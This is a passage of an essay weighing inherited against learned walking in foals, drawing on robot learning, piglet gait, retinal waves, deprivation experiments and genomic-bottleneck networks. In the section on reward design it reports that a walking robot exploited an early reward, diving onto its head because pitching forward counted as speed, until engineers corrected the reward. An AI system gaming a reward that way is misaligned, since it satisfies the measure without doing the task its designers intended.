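Both programs learned from scratch, but neither was a blank slate, and what the engineers built in bears directly on Karpathy's claim.

Smith and colleagues let one joint in each leg turn only about 11 degrees either side of a default pose, and the other two about 23 degrees. In simulation, they found that the robot made no progress without such limits. So Karpathy is right about a robot that flails through its full range of movement, but not about one whose random movements stay close to a sensible posture. A foal's anatomy also limits its joints, and inherited reflexes might narrow its movements much further. If they do, a learner in the foal's brain could start with random outputs without its legs flailing.

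The researchers also changed the default pose, because the one they had used in simulation led to more failures on the real robot. They had to choose how strongly the motors resisted sudden movement, because the simulated robot was unstable with too little resistance and couldn't reach the target speed with too much. The final 20 minutes of training used no simulated data, but the researchers had already used simulation to find settings that worked. This preparation is a small version of the outer loop that Karpathy attributes to evolution, since it created conditions in which the robot could learn to walk but didn't specify how to walk.

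The researchers also designed the reward. The robot received up to one point at every step for moving forward at roughly the right speed, with a small penalty for turning. An earlier version of the reward measured speed in the direction the robot's body pointed, and the robot learned to dive onto its head because pitching towards the floor counted as moving fast. The researchers corrected this by measuring speed parallel to the ground. An animal that learned to walk by trial and error would also need a reward that didn't encourage it to fall over.

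The robot that started on its back needed more guidance. Its reward had five parts, which took effect one after another. It first earned points for being the right way up, then for having its hips, shoulders and knees near the angles of a standing pose, and then for moving forward. The engineers had therefore specified what standing looks like and in which order to learn things. A foal might have inherited similar rewards, but it would then have inherited a good deal of information about standing.

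Neither robot did everything a foal does. They walked without cameras, using only their sense of their own movements, and had nobody to follow. Researchers moved them when they reached the edge of the training area. The robots learned one gait for one purpose, while a foal soon has to turn, stop, lie down, get up again and find milk. But both results date from 2022, so they show only the least that learning robots can do.

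### Attempts, and what a fall costs

| | Smith and colleagues' robot | Wu and colleagues' robot | Costelloe's zebra foal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Near a standing pose | On its back | On the ground, just born |
| **Stands** | No need to learn it | About 25 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| **Walks** | Within 20 minutes | About 1 hour | Steadily within 40 minutes |
| **After a fall** | A ready-made routine gets it up | Has to learn to get up | Gets itself up |
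| **Reward** | Forward speed | Upright position, then standing pose, then forward speed | Unknown |

On time alone, the foal has no clear advantage over the robots. If it sent a new set of commands to its muscles 20 times a second, as the robots do, it would send 48,000 sets in 40 minutes. Smith and colleagues' robot needed fewer than 20,000. But the foal's total assumes that it moves constantly, and a newborn spends many of its first minutes lying down.

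Standing gives a closer comparison. The bison calves in the table first tried to stand at about 3 minutes and succeeded at about 11, so they had roughly 8 minutes to learn from their failures. The table doesn't give the number of attempts, but if each took 15 seconds, including the fall, a calf would have had about 32. Wu and colleagues' robot took about 20 minutes, or 24,000 commands at 20 a second, to learn to stand after first landing on its feet. At the same rate, the calves' 8 minutes would hold 9,600 commands. The calves were therefore two to three times as fast as the robot, and the difference would be larger if they rested between attempts. This difference isn't so large that only inherited skill could explain it, because a somewhat better learner with somewhat better rewards might match the calves.

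Dairy calves had more time to learn. They first tried to stand an average of 17 minutes after birth and succeeded after another 20 to 40 minutes, which is about as long as the robot took.

Failure is far more dangerous for a foal than it was for Smith and colleagues' robot. When the robot tipped too far, the program ended the attempt and a routine from an earlier project put the robot back on its feet. Indoors it fell on foam tiles, and a colleague had printed a protective shell for it. The robot could fall as often as it needed to, as long as nothing broke.

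A foal has to stand before it can suckle, and it can't wait long. Cingottini and colleagues explain that vets treat a foal as critically ill if it nurses poorly, grows weaker or stays down. At the Italian farm, the typical foal first suckled 140 minutes after birth. Staff measured the blood sugar of 102 foals at birth, and 27 already had too little. Foals also get their early protection against infection from the mare's first milk, and 12 of the 92 foals tested a day after birth had received less than they should. In the wild, a foal that can't get up is also easy prey. According to Nemo's article, this is why animals of open grassland walk so early. Deer can leave a fawn hidden among plants for days, but a savannah has few places to hide.

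Natural selection would therefore strongly favour any foal that had less to learn. It would also favour foals that stood up reliably. All 144 foals at the Italian farm eventually stood, and Cingottini and colleagues cite death rates from all causes of no more than 1.7% in the first 48 hours. The robots have no comparable record. Four successes in four runs on flat ground are too few to show that the method is reliable, because one that failed half the time would still succeed in all four runs in one of every 16 sets of four, on average. Wu and colleagues show only one run of the robot that started on its back.

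This doesn't prove that foals inherit the skill itself, because evolution could have made a learning process reliable, much as engineers do by adjusting a program's settings. But evolution would have to narrow down what the foal tries first and what counts as success. The more it did so, the less the foal would have to learn, and the closer a defender of learning would come to Karpathy's position.

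### What the first steps look like

The robots show that 40 minutes can be enough to learn to walk, so a short time between birth and walking isn't enough to establish premise 2. The animal's earliest movements are better evidence, because if its first steps already have the right pattern, it can't have learned that pattern since birth. Smith and colleagues' robot, by contrast, spent its first few minutes shuffling backwards.

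Aerts and colleagues studied this in piglets, which are also precocial. They filmed 14 piglets of normal weight and 11 unusually small ones nine times between birth and four days of age, walking at a speed the piglets chose. Healthy piglets stand and walk at birth, so they had hardly any practice before the first recordings. The timing of the legs relative to one another did not change over the four days.

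The piglets did walk slightly faster as the days passed, because their strides got longer. A short-legged animal takes shorter steps even if it walks in the same way, so the researchers measured distances relative to hip height and adjusted the times to match, to separate the effects of better control from those of growth. On these adjusted measures, the gait stopped changing after about four hours.

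Aerts and colleagues attribute this early change to rapid maturation of the nerves and muscles. It could also come from practice, since piglets walk a lot in four hours, and film of normal development can't separate the two. The small piglets the researchers picked were weak at birth and weighed about half as much as the others. Other studies report that such piglets move about less than their littermates. If practice drove the improvement, the small piglets should have fallen behind, but their adjusted gait was largely identical. This favours maturation, but not decisively, because without a count of each piglet's steps we can't tell how much less the small ones practised.

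Horses may be similar. Rogers and Dittmer note that a horse's pattern of movement changes so little as it grows up that researchers speak of a "kinematic fingerprint". Some animals that can't walk at birth also show early coordination. Rat pups don't walk on their own until about two weeks old, but *Gait Transitions in Human Infants* reports that they can make coordinated stepping movements before then if someone supports their weight.

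Premise 2 therefore holds much more firmly for the rhythm of a piglet's legs than for walking as a whole, because balance, speed and stride length all had at least a few hours in which practice could improve them. *Does intrauterine crowding affect locomotor development?*, another study of piglets, describes the coordination between the legs as innate. The recordings support that description if "innate" means only that the coordination is there from the first steps. They don't rule out learning before birth, because a piglet can move its legs in the womb.

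## Maturation and experience before birth

A foal is born about eleven months after conception. Its brain has been growing for most of that time, and it has been moving in the womb. The argument from newborn animals therefore needs separate evidence for its third premise, that the animals learned nothing before birth.

### Counting from conception

Hoofed animals walk within hours of birth, rodents and small carnivores need days or weeks, and humans need about a year. To explain these differences, Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009), in *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans*, compared 24 mammal species, including sheep, guinea pigs, camels, aardvarks, chimpanzees and humans, and counted the time to walking from conception rather than from birth. Adult brain mass then accounted for 94% of the variation between species. Leg anatomy accounted for another 3.8%, with species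 that put their heels on the ground, as humans do, starting later than those that walk on their toes.

A model based on the other 23 species predicted almost perfectly when humans start walking, according to Medical Xpress' *Why newborn babies can't walk* (2009). Horses also fit the pattern because of their long gestation. Gestation length correlated with when walking starts in most species, but not in humans, whose brains do more of their growing after birth.

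A baby that walks on its first birthday does so about 21 months after conception, and a foal does so after about eleven. The baby takes about twice as long as the foal counting from conception, but thousands of times as long counting from birth. The foal walks so soon after birth because it is born at a later stage of brain development, not because it learns or matures exceptionally fast. According to *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, evolution delayed birth in large hoofed animals such as sheep and elk until their circuits for walking were ready, rather than speeding up the growth of those circuits or of the brain as a whole.

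Brain mass predicts when both babies and foals first walk, even though babies have a year outside the womb to practise and foals have almost none. This is evidence against the idea that practice after birth sets the date of the first step. Differences between children in the age of walking also seem to begin early. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking*, which covers more than 70,000 infants, links the age of walking to genes that are especially active in the brain between 19 and 24 weeks after conception.

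But such a correlation can't separate growth from learning. A larger brain may take longer to build, or it may have more to learn, and a fetus that moves is gaining experience as well as growing. The date of the first step also doesn't show how well the animal walks. Toddlers who have just started walking don't yet swing over each leg like a pendulum, as adults do, and *The Role of Walking Experience in the Emergence of Gait Harmony* reports that they develop this motion over their first few months of walking.

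### How the spinal cord produces a stepping rhythm

Piglets get the timing of their legs right from their first steps, largely because of networks of nerve cells in the spinal cord called central pattern generators. In a simple version, one group of cells drives the muscles that bend a leg, a second group drives the muscles that straighten it, and each group inhibits the other. The active group keeps the other silent at first, but as it gradually tires, it inhibits the other less, and the other takes over. This alternation bends and straightens the leg in a steady rhythm without the brain having to command each movement. Connections across the cord coordinate the left leg with the right.

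The neurophysiologist Francesco Lacquaniti and colleagues suggest that all walking vertebrates may use such a system despite their different bodies, as Science News reports in *Two feet or four, software is the same*.

These networks begin to form long before an animal walks. Chemical signals in the embryo vary along and across the spinal cord and switch on different genes in different cells. The cells become distinct types, and each type grows fibres towards particular target cells, which it then excites or inhibits. Different networks may mature at different times. Chicks can run almost as well as adult birds at an age when their walking is less mature, and *Emergence of Different Gaits in Infancy* suggests that the cells for fast movement develop early in chicks, as they do in zebrafish.

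If a pattern generator forms by growth alone, a foal doesn't have to learn the rhythm of its legs, though its balance would still have to come from something else. However, nerve cells in an embryo fire while they are connecting to one another, and that activity might adjust the connections, so a circuit that works at birth may already have had a good deal of training.

### Twitching limbs and calling ducklings

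A fetus could get some of that training by moving. The Horse, a trade magazine, reports van Weeren's view that movement and loading in the uterus partly explain why a foal's bones can carry it so soon after birth. The same movements also send signals back to the brain.

Mark Blumberg, a neuroscientist who studies infant rats, thinks that such signals help an animal learn about its body. Sleeping pups twitch constantly. A twitch often moves a single limb while the rest of the body lies still, which makes it easy to tell which sensation goes with which muscle. Blumberg's recordings show that the sensations reach the pups' brains, but not that a pup needs them to walk. These pups have already been born, but a foal passes through a comparable stage in the womb. The walking robot in the previous section started with about a minute of random movements, whereas a fetus can make them for months with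 no risk of falling.

A fetus can't learn everything about walking before birth. It floats in fluid and never has to hold itself up on four legs, so it has little chance to practise balance.

The evidence for prenatal learning is stronger in hearing. Newly hatched ducklings prefer a mother duck's call to a hen's, even if they hatched in an incubator and never heard either. This preference appears to depend on what they hear inside the egg. Duck embryos start to call before they hatch, and the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb tested whether they learn from their own voices. He muted embryos before they began to call and kept them where they couldn't hear others. After hatching, they didn't reliably choose the duck over the hen. Muted embryos that heard recordings of duckling calls kept the normal preference.

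An embryo's call differs from its mother's, so the ducklings hadn't simply memorised her call. But their preference still depended on something they heard in the egg, and no test that began at hatching would have revealed that dependence. Premise 3 is therefore false for at least one skill of one precocial animal. Choosing between two calls is very different from running, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a foal is born untrained.

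### Waves in the retina

The retina is the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Before it responds to any image, its cells fire in bursts that spread across it in waves. Researchers have recorded these retinal waves in chicks, turtles, cats, rats and ferrets, according to *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*.

*A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* gives the timing of the three kinds of retinal waves in mice. Diffuse waves start about sixteen days after conception and continue until birth. For the next ten days or so, starburst amacrine cells drive slow waves across large parts of the retina about once a minute. Other cells then produce faster waves until the eyes open, about two weeks after birth. Most of this activity therefore happens after birth but before the mice can see.

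A retinal wave makes neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time and distant cells fire at different times. If the brain follows a simple rule that strengthens connections between cells that fire together, fibres from neighbouring points in the retina will end up at neighbouring points in the brain, forming an orderly map of the visual field. If the two eyes produce their waves at different times, the same rule will also separate their fibres. Arroyo and Feller (2016), in *Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry*, review evidence that the waves help with both. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* describes recordings from living mice in which each retinal wave sets off a matching wave in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that processes vision.

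In 2021, researchers reported in *Science* that the waves may also prepare mice to see movement. They found that between the eighth and eleventh days after birth, the waves tend to travel from the side of the retina nearer the ear to the side nearer the nose. This closely matches how the image moves across the retina when a mouse runs forward. The scene slides from front to back, but the lens reverses the image, so it crosses the retina from the ear side to the nose side.

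The researchers traced the direction of the waves to uneven inhibition from the starburst cells, which are part of the circuit that detects motion in the adult retina. When they then interfered with the waves' directional bias, cells in the superior colliculus became less selective about the direction of movement, according to *Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction* (May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva, 2024). David Berson, a vision scientist who was not involved in the work, told Williams in *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision* that evolution had built a visual system able to simulate what the animal would later see.

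*The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction selectivity in the mouse retina* complicates this account. In mutant mice that lacked the normal waves of the first week, the retinas almost lost the ability to distinguish horizontal directions, even though the later waves still had the usual directional bias. Normal mice raised without visual experience still developed the ability. It therefore depends heavily on the early waves and little on sight, but the researchers couldn't explain how the waves produce the effect.

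Activity can affect development in two ways. Cells may need to fire to mature, whatever the pattern, or the pattern of firing may determine which connections they form. Only the second would count as learning. Stopping the waves doesn't separate the two possibilities. The 2021 experiment was a better test because it altered the waves' direction.

### Networks trained on simulated waves

Computer models can at least show whether retinal waves contain structure that a visual system could learn from. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, argue that the visual system may learn in much the same way from its own activity at first and from images of the world later. Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, used a method that extracts slowly changing features to analyze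 simulated waves. The resulting units resembled some cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images.

Later researchers used retinal waves as training data for larger networks. In *ReWaRD* (2023), convolutional networks trained on simulated waves developed features much like those of the human visual cortex. Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues used films of real retinas as well as simulations in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023). Their network became significantly better at recognising an object that had moved to another part of the picture.

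May and colleagues also ran a test that was closer to an animal's first sight of the world. They showed networks ten frames of a film and trained them to predict the eleventh. The film imitated what a mouse sees as it runs down a corridor. Networks that had first trained on waves made better predictions before they had seen any of the corridor, and then learned faster. By the end of training, the networks that had not trained on waves had caught up.

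The advantage remained when waves replaced the first round of corridor film instead of being added to it, so extra training time doesn't explain it. When the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer, the network learned more slowly than the intact ones, so the advantage depended on which connections were strong and not just on the size of the weights. The direction of the waves hardly mattered, and squares moving across the screen worked about as well as realistic waves. A temporary lead is valuable to an animal that must see well on its first day, but these results give little support to the idea that the brain needs waves matched specifically to forward movement.

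All these convolutional networks had the built-in assumptions about images described in the first section. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) avoided most of these assumptions by using transformers without convolutional layers. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. They generated up to 160,000 images of waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. The learning rule made the network represent images similarly if they appeared within the same 300 milliseconds, and differently if they were further apart.

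The untrained networks had none of the three features the researchers were looking for. After training, the early layers responded in an orderly way to the angles of lines, the later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and units in later layers drew on larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have a similar organisation. Networks that received the same images in scrambled order developed none of these features, so the smooth movement of the waves was essential.

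Pandey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that there is no need to suppose that genes play a central role in organising the visual system. Their networks show that learning from waves could produce the organisation, but not that it does so in an animal, where genes might produce the same result in another way. Genes also build the retina that makes the waves. One of the three features may be less impressive than it sounds, because waves contain no colour, so training on them might simply teach a network to ignore it.

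The amount of training is at least realistic. Each 300-millisecond window held three images, so the 160,000 images amount to about four and a half hours of waves. The networks went through them 100 times, for a total of about 18 and a half days. A chick spends about three weeks in the egg, though its retina produces waves for only part of that time.

### Animals that developed without neural activity

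The most direct way to find out whether an animal needs training before birth is to prevent that training. In 1926 the psychologist Leonard Carmichael raised salamander and frog embryos in chloretone, an anaesthetic, until untreated embryos of the same age were swimming. When he moved the anaesthetised embryos to fresh water, they soon swam as well as the others. Experimenters of that period assumed the drug had stopped all neural activity, but they couldn't measure that activity.

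*Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert, 2024) reports experiments on zebrafish larvae, which turn and swim with a moving scene so that a current doesn't carry them away. To do this, a larva must see movement, work out its direction, add up the evidence over several seconds, and choose a turn. When the researchers projected moving stripes beneath six-day-old larvae, about 96% of turns were in the direction the stripes were moving.

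First, the researchers raised larvae in complete darkness. On their first trial with the stripes, the larvae turned correctly 94% of the time. But they had already been swimming for days, and their nerve cells had been firing normally.

The researchers therefore raised other larvae in tricaine, a drug that blocks action potentials, the electrical pulses nerve cells use to signal over a distance. The treatment began 36 hours after fertilisation, before spontaneous activity starts, and lasted until the sixth day. Electrical recordings confirmed that the pulses had stopped. When the researchers washed the drug out, every larva could swim. At first 55% of turns were correct, barely better than chance, but this rose to 75% within about two hours, 89% after six hours and 93% after a day.

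The slow improvement was mostly due to the anaesthetic wearing off, although it looks like rapid learning. The larvae spent the recovery period in the dark, and the researchers found better evidence by recording from their brains as they recovered. Each cell preferred a particular direction of movement as soon as it responded at all, whereas cells that were learning should have responded to any movement at first and become selective later. Larvae of the same age that had developed normally and then spent one hour in the drug recovered in the same way, only faster.

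The treated larvae swam less than half as often as untreated fish, even after a long recovery. Many had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders, which may explain the difference, but Barabási and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern generators for swimming may need activity to mature fully. The drug also didn't block all communication between cells, which could still release small amounts of neurotransmitter and exchange slower calcium signals.

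Fish do well without any activity, but mice do badly without their early waves. Barabási and colleagues suggest that many deprivation experiments create unfair competition. If an experimenter closes one of a kitten's eyes, fibres from the open eye take over its territory in the brain. If both eyes stay closed, the visual cortex develops much more normally. Silencing the whole brain removes the competition. This explains the kittens well, but it fits the mutant mice less well, because their defect was in the retina, where other senses hardly compete. Fish and mice may simply differ, or waves may refine a rough structure that growth has already produced. Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues (2018) report in *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* that even in zebrafish, visual experience affects the details of the brain's main visual area, although its basic structure forms without input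 from the eyes.

For mammals, the evidence from completely blocking signals between nerve cells is mostly anatomical. Barabási and colleagues cite mouse embryos in which a genetic change stopped nerve cells from releasing neurotransmitter. Their brains looked normal down to the finest structure, but such mice die at birth, so nobody could test what the brains could do.

Brain organoids, small pieces of tissue that researchers grow from human stem cells, offer another approach because they have no senses or body. *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* describes spontaneous firing in networks with many weak connections and a few strong ones. In 2025, other researchers reported that organoid cells also fire in recurring sequences, which the researchers consider preconfigured. The cells' own activity could have shaped these sequences, so they are evidence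 only that such order can arise without sensory experience. We don't know whether the sequences would help an animal.

| Experiment | What was missing | Ability or circuit tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted duck embryos | The sound of embryonic calls | Choice of the mother's call | Preference no longer reliable |
| Mutant mice | Normal retinal waves in the first week | Motion detection in the retina | Horizontal selectivity almost lost |
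| Amphibian embryos in chloretone | Probably all action potentials | Swimming | Normal soon after waking |
| Zebrafish in darkness | Sight | Turning with a moving scene | Almost normal |
| Zebrafish in tricaine | Action potentials | Swimming, and turning with a moving scene | Accurate turns, but infrequent swimming |
| Mouse embryos | Release of neurotransmitter | Brain anatomy | Normal, behaviour untestable |
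| Human organoids | Senses and a body | Order of firing | Recurring sequences |

None of these experiments tested walking. Barabási and colleagues mention newborn zebras galloping with the herd as a behaviour one would expect evolution to hard-wire, but their evidence is about fish. The swimming results make it plausible that a foal's stepping rhythm needs no practice, but they are much less informative about how the foal balances on land.

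### Lorenz and Lehrman on instinct

Biologists argued over how to interpret such experiments long before anyone could block all activity in a brain. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz held that animals have instincts, inborn patterns of behaviour that belong to a species as much as the shape of its bones. The usual test was to raise an animal in isolation and count a behaviour as innate if the animal still performed it.

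In 1953, the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that raising an animal in isolation shows only which experiences it doesn't need to develop a behaviour. An isolated animal still has a body, lives at some temperature, stands on a floor and feels its own movements, and any of these might contribute. He cited observations that chick embryos' heads move with their heartbeats, and suggested that pecking might develop partly from such movements. He also complained that calling a behaviour "innate" suggests we have explained how it develops, when we have only ruled out one cause. Gottlieb's ducklings later provided an example of what Lehrman meant.

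Lorenz replied in the 1960s by asking how behaviour comes to fit the world. He accepted that every behaviour needs an environment in which to develop, but argued that the information behind that fit must come from either the individual's experience or natural selection among its ancestors. A zebrafish raised in darkness turns with a moving scene the first time it sees one. It can't have learned in the dark that a sliding scene means it is drifting in a current, so it must have inherited that information.

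This is a good answer to where the information comes from, but it leaves Lehrman's question open. Inherited information might reach the adult brain through direct wiring, through spontaneous activity that adjusts the wiring, or both, and people who design learning machines need to know which.

### When the genome supplies the training data

Retinal waves are the hardest case to classify as innate or learned. If the 2021 account is correct, a mouse's genes build a retina that produces activity similar to what the mouse would see when moving forward, and its brain becomes sensitive to motion by learning from this activity before its eyes open.

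The sensitivity is innate in the sense that a mouse with closed eyes has never experienced a moving scene. It is innate by Lorenz's test too, because the information came from the mouse's ancestors. But the circuit may also have learned from scratch, if its responses were useless at first and became useful only because the waves changed its connections. The two descriptions conflict only if learning must always draw on the outside world. Albert and colleagues accurately call the process "innate learning".

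An experimenter could test whether the cells learn from the waves by reversing the waves' direction. If the cells came to prefer the opposite direction, they must have been learning from the pattern. If they developed normally, the waves only helped them grow. The evidence from mice and artificial networks is too mixed to predict the result with confidence.

Twitches, unlike the waves, give a pup experience of its actual body. A pup that learns which muscle moves its paw would learn something different if the paw were longer. This is ordinary learning that starts early, and Sutton could cite it as support. The waves offer him weaker support because, although they are compatible with a single learning rule that works both before and after birth, their data come from a generator shaped by evolution rather than from raw experience of the world.

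Karpathy left open the question of how DNA could encode useful connection strengths, and retinal waves also provide part of the answer. For a circuit that the waves have trained, DNA needs to specify only a source of suitable activity and a rule for learning from it, rather than the connections themselves.

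## How a genome can carry a skill

An animal can inherit a skill only if its genome has room for it, no matter how DNA encodes useful connection strengths. The genome's capacity is easy to estimate roughly, and people on both sides of the debate cite the estimate.

### The size of a genome and the size of a brain

DNA is a long chain of units called nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds, so it can store two bits of information. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or three quarters of a gigabyte.

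Zador compared this with the space needed for a full list of the brain's connections. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells, each with at least 1,000 synapses, the contacts through which one cell signals to another. That makes about 10¹⁴ synapses, and the list must include the target cell of each one. Specifying one cell among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, because 37 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one item among 2³⁷ (about 137 billion). The whole list would take 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

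Dividing the two numbers shows that the genome is about 600,000 times too small. Zador gives the shortfall as "at least six orders of magnitude", or a factor of at least a million, which is slightly too high. The difference doesn't affect his conclusion, because two of his simplifications understate the shortfall. He ignored the strengths of the connections, which would add a few bits per synapse, and he assumed that every nucleotide helps to wire the brain. If only a tenth of them did, the factor would be about 6 million.

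The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, calculate that a table recording whether each possible pair of the worm's nerve cells is connected needs only about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, so the worm could inherit a complete list of its connections using less than a thousandth of its DNA.

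A human can't inherit such a list, but human wiring doesn't have to be left to chance or learning. Zador gives the example of a nervous system laid out as a grid, in which every cell connects to its four nearest neighbours. That one rule specifies all the wiring, whether the grid has a hundred cells or a billion. The genome's small size rules out only wiring that has no description much shorter than the full list. Zador calls the need to encode a large brain's wiring in a small genome the "genomic bottleneck".

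### Opposite conclusions from the same count

Zador concludes that the genome contains compressed rules for wiring the brain, which produce behaviour the animal doesn't have to learn. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same mismatch, that evolution gives us "the algorithm to find the knowledge" and not the knowledge itself. (He put the genome at three gigabytes, which is four times too much unless each nucleotide takes up a whole byte, but the correct figure would strengthen his argument.) Karpathy accepted that there must be "some miraculous compression".

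*Lost in translation*'s third conclusion is that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone, because people can share only what their genomes and surroundings specify identically. The argument holds for any detail that has no short description. But a grid is the same in everyone and takes hardly any DNA to specify, so the number of synapses alone doesn't show how much brains differ.

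Patel's inference would work if every useful piece of knowledge were about as large as a brain. We can judge whether walking is that large from the size of a program that does something similar. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated cheetah forward as fast as possible. The network receives 17 measurements of the body's position and speed, and sets the turning force at six joints. It has 6,092 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). At a generous 32 bits each, they take up about 195,000 bits. The human genome could hold about 30,000 copies of this network. Zador notes that the human genome is about average in size for a mammal, so the estimate should be roughly right for a foal too.

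A real foal has far more muscles than the simulated cheetah has joints, and it has to balance, steer and find its mother. But even an uncompressed controller a thousand times larger than the cheetah's would take up only about 3% of the genome. So the size of DNA is no reason to think that a foal must learn to walk. Patel's argument is much stronger for a library's worth of knowledge. The version of Llama 3 he mentions has 70 billion weights, and storing them at 16 bits each would take nearly 190 genomes.

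The count doesn't establish Zador's conclusion either. Besides the grid, he gives another example of a short rule, which is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This rule also specifies a very complicated network in a few words, but someone still has to search for that network. An animal that inherited such a rule would have to learn, as Patel supposes. So a small genome could contain either a finished skill in compressed form or instructions for acquiring one.

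Research on the worm *C. elegans* provides some evidence that inherited wiring carries part of a skill. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) cites a study that copied the worm's connections into a simulated worm. Starting from this wiring, the simulated worm needed relatively little data to learn to swim. However, *C. elegans* is the only animal discussed here whose genome has room for a full list of its connections.

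### A small network that builds a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues wanted to know whether a compressed genome could hold a finished skill for a brain with too many connections to list individually. They used a large artificial network to perform the task and a small one, the genomic network, to stand in for DNA.

Every unit in the large network has a label made of binary digits, or bits. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, each label is ten bits long. For a unit that receives one pixel of the image, five bits give the pixel's horizontal position and five its vertical position. The researchers compare the bits to molecules on the surface of a nerve cell, which growing fibres use to find their targets. The genomic network takes the labels of two connected units, 20 bits in all, and outputs a single number, the strength, or weight, of their connection. It does this for every pair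 of connected units to set all the large network's weights.

The researchers then had to find a genomic network whose output was any good. They did this in a loop:

1. They gave the large network random weights and trained it briefly on its task.
2. They trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels. It was too small to memorise them, so it could capture only their regularities.
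3. They replaced the large network's weights with the output of the genomic network.
4. They trained the large network briefly from this new starting point and returned to step 2.

For the digits, they repeated the loop 500 times. Then they tested the large network as the genomic network had built it, with no further training, on images that neither network had seen.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Result before any training | Result of ordinary training |
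|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3.3 million | 492-fold | Nearly as good as after training | Roughly double the untrained score |
| Simulated cheetah | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Nearly as good as after training | Fast, but often in odd postures |

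Random guessing would get 10% of the digits and photographs right. In BeamRider, the untrained network still played very well at about 3,500-fold compression. The cheetah controller shrank much less, perhaps because it was already so small, but at 4.9-fold compression it would need only about 40,000 bits.

The cheetah task is the closest of these to what a foal does. With random weights, the cheetah thrashed on the spot. After thousands of attempts, ordinary training produced cheetahs that moved quickly, but many of them tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs. The cheetahs built by the genomic network ran normally from their first attempt. Shuvaev and colleagues think the compression discouraged the stranger solutions, much as a preference for simple rules keeps a learner from fitting chance patterns in its data.

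In another test, the researchers shuffled the weights that the genomic network had produced for the digit task. The large network's accuracy fell to chance, so the skill depended on which units were strongly connected. But the shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights. An animal could therefore benefit from inheriting just the right mixture of strong and weak connections, which takes hardly any DNA to specify.

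The method also scales well. Doubling the number of units adds only one digit to each label, and 37 digits would be enough to label every cell in a human brain. Zador's list needs 37 bits for each of the 10¹⁴ synapses, whereas here the genome stores only the small network that reads the labels. It doesn't need to store the labels because a developing animal can produce them as it grows, for instance through the chemical signals that vary along the spinal cord. The network can be small only if the wiring follows regular rules, and more irregular wiring would require a larger one.

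The experiment's biggest weakness as a model of evolution is that the genomic network copies weights the large network has already learned. This is Lamarckian inheritance, as if a foal could inherit what its mother had learned about galloping. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic, but they used it because it is far quicker than natural selection, and they argue that the outcome is similar. Their results show that a small genome can hold a skill, but not that blind variation and selection would produce that genome.

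A skill might also require fewer precisely set connection strengths than these networks have. In 2019, Adam Gaier and David Ha searched for "weight agnostic" networks, whose layout lets them perform a task without carefully chosen connection strengths, or weights. Shuvaev and colleagues cite this as a rare earlier attempt to improve how a network performs before it learns. If parts of a brain work this way, the genome has to specify only which cells connect, and the exact strength of each synapse matters much less.

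### Using inherited wiring for something new

Zador suspects that the genome's small size is an advantage. Evolution could have produced a larger one, since a lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human. A tight limit might force evolution to keep wiring that is useful for many purposes and drop wiring that suits only one. If so, the limit should help an animal with tasks its ancestors never faced.

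Shuvaev and colleagues tested this by training the genomic network on one task and then using it to set the initial weights of a network for another. In their first attempt, a network built for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, apparently because it had to unlearn the digits first.

Going from the colour photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through the house-number pictures, while one that started with all the weights learned from the photographs needed only one. A network that started with the compressed version of those weights also needed one pass, even though the genomic network had only about 1/92 as many parameters.

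The benefit came mainly from the early layers, which respond to simple features of an image. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes with the compressed weights and 4.8 with the originals. When they transferred only the last two layers, which are more specific to the photographs, the network learned more slowly than one with random weights.

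*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, makes this look less general. It also tested the reverse direction, from house numbers to photographs. The transferred weights helped, but compressing them made no significant difference. Transfer from clothing to digits was no better than transfer from digits to clothing.

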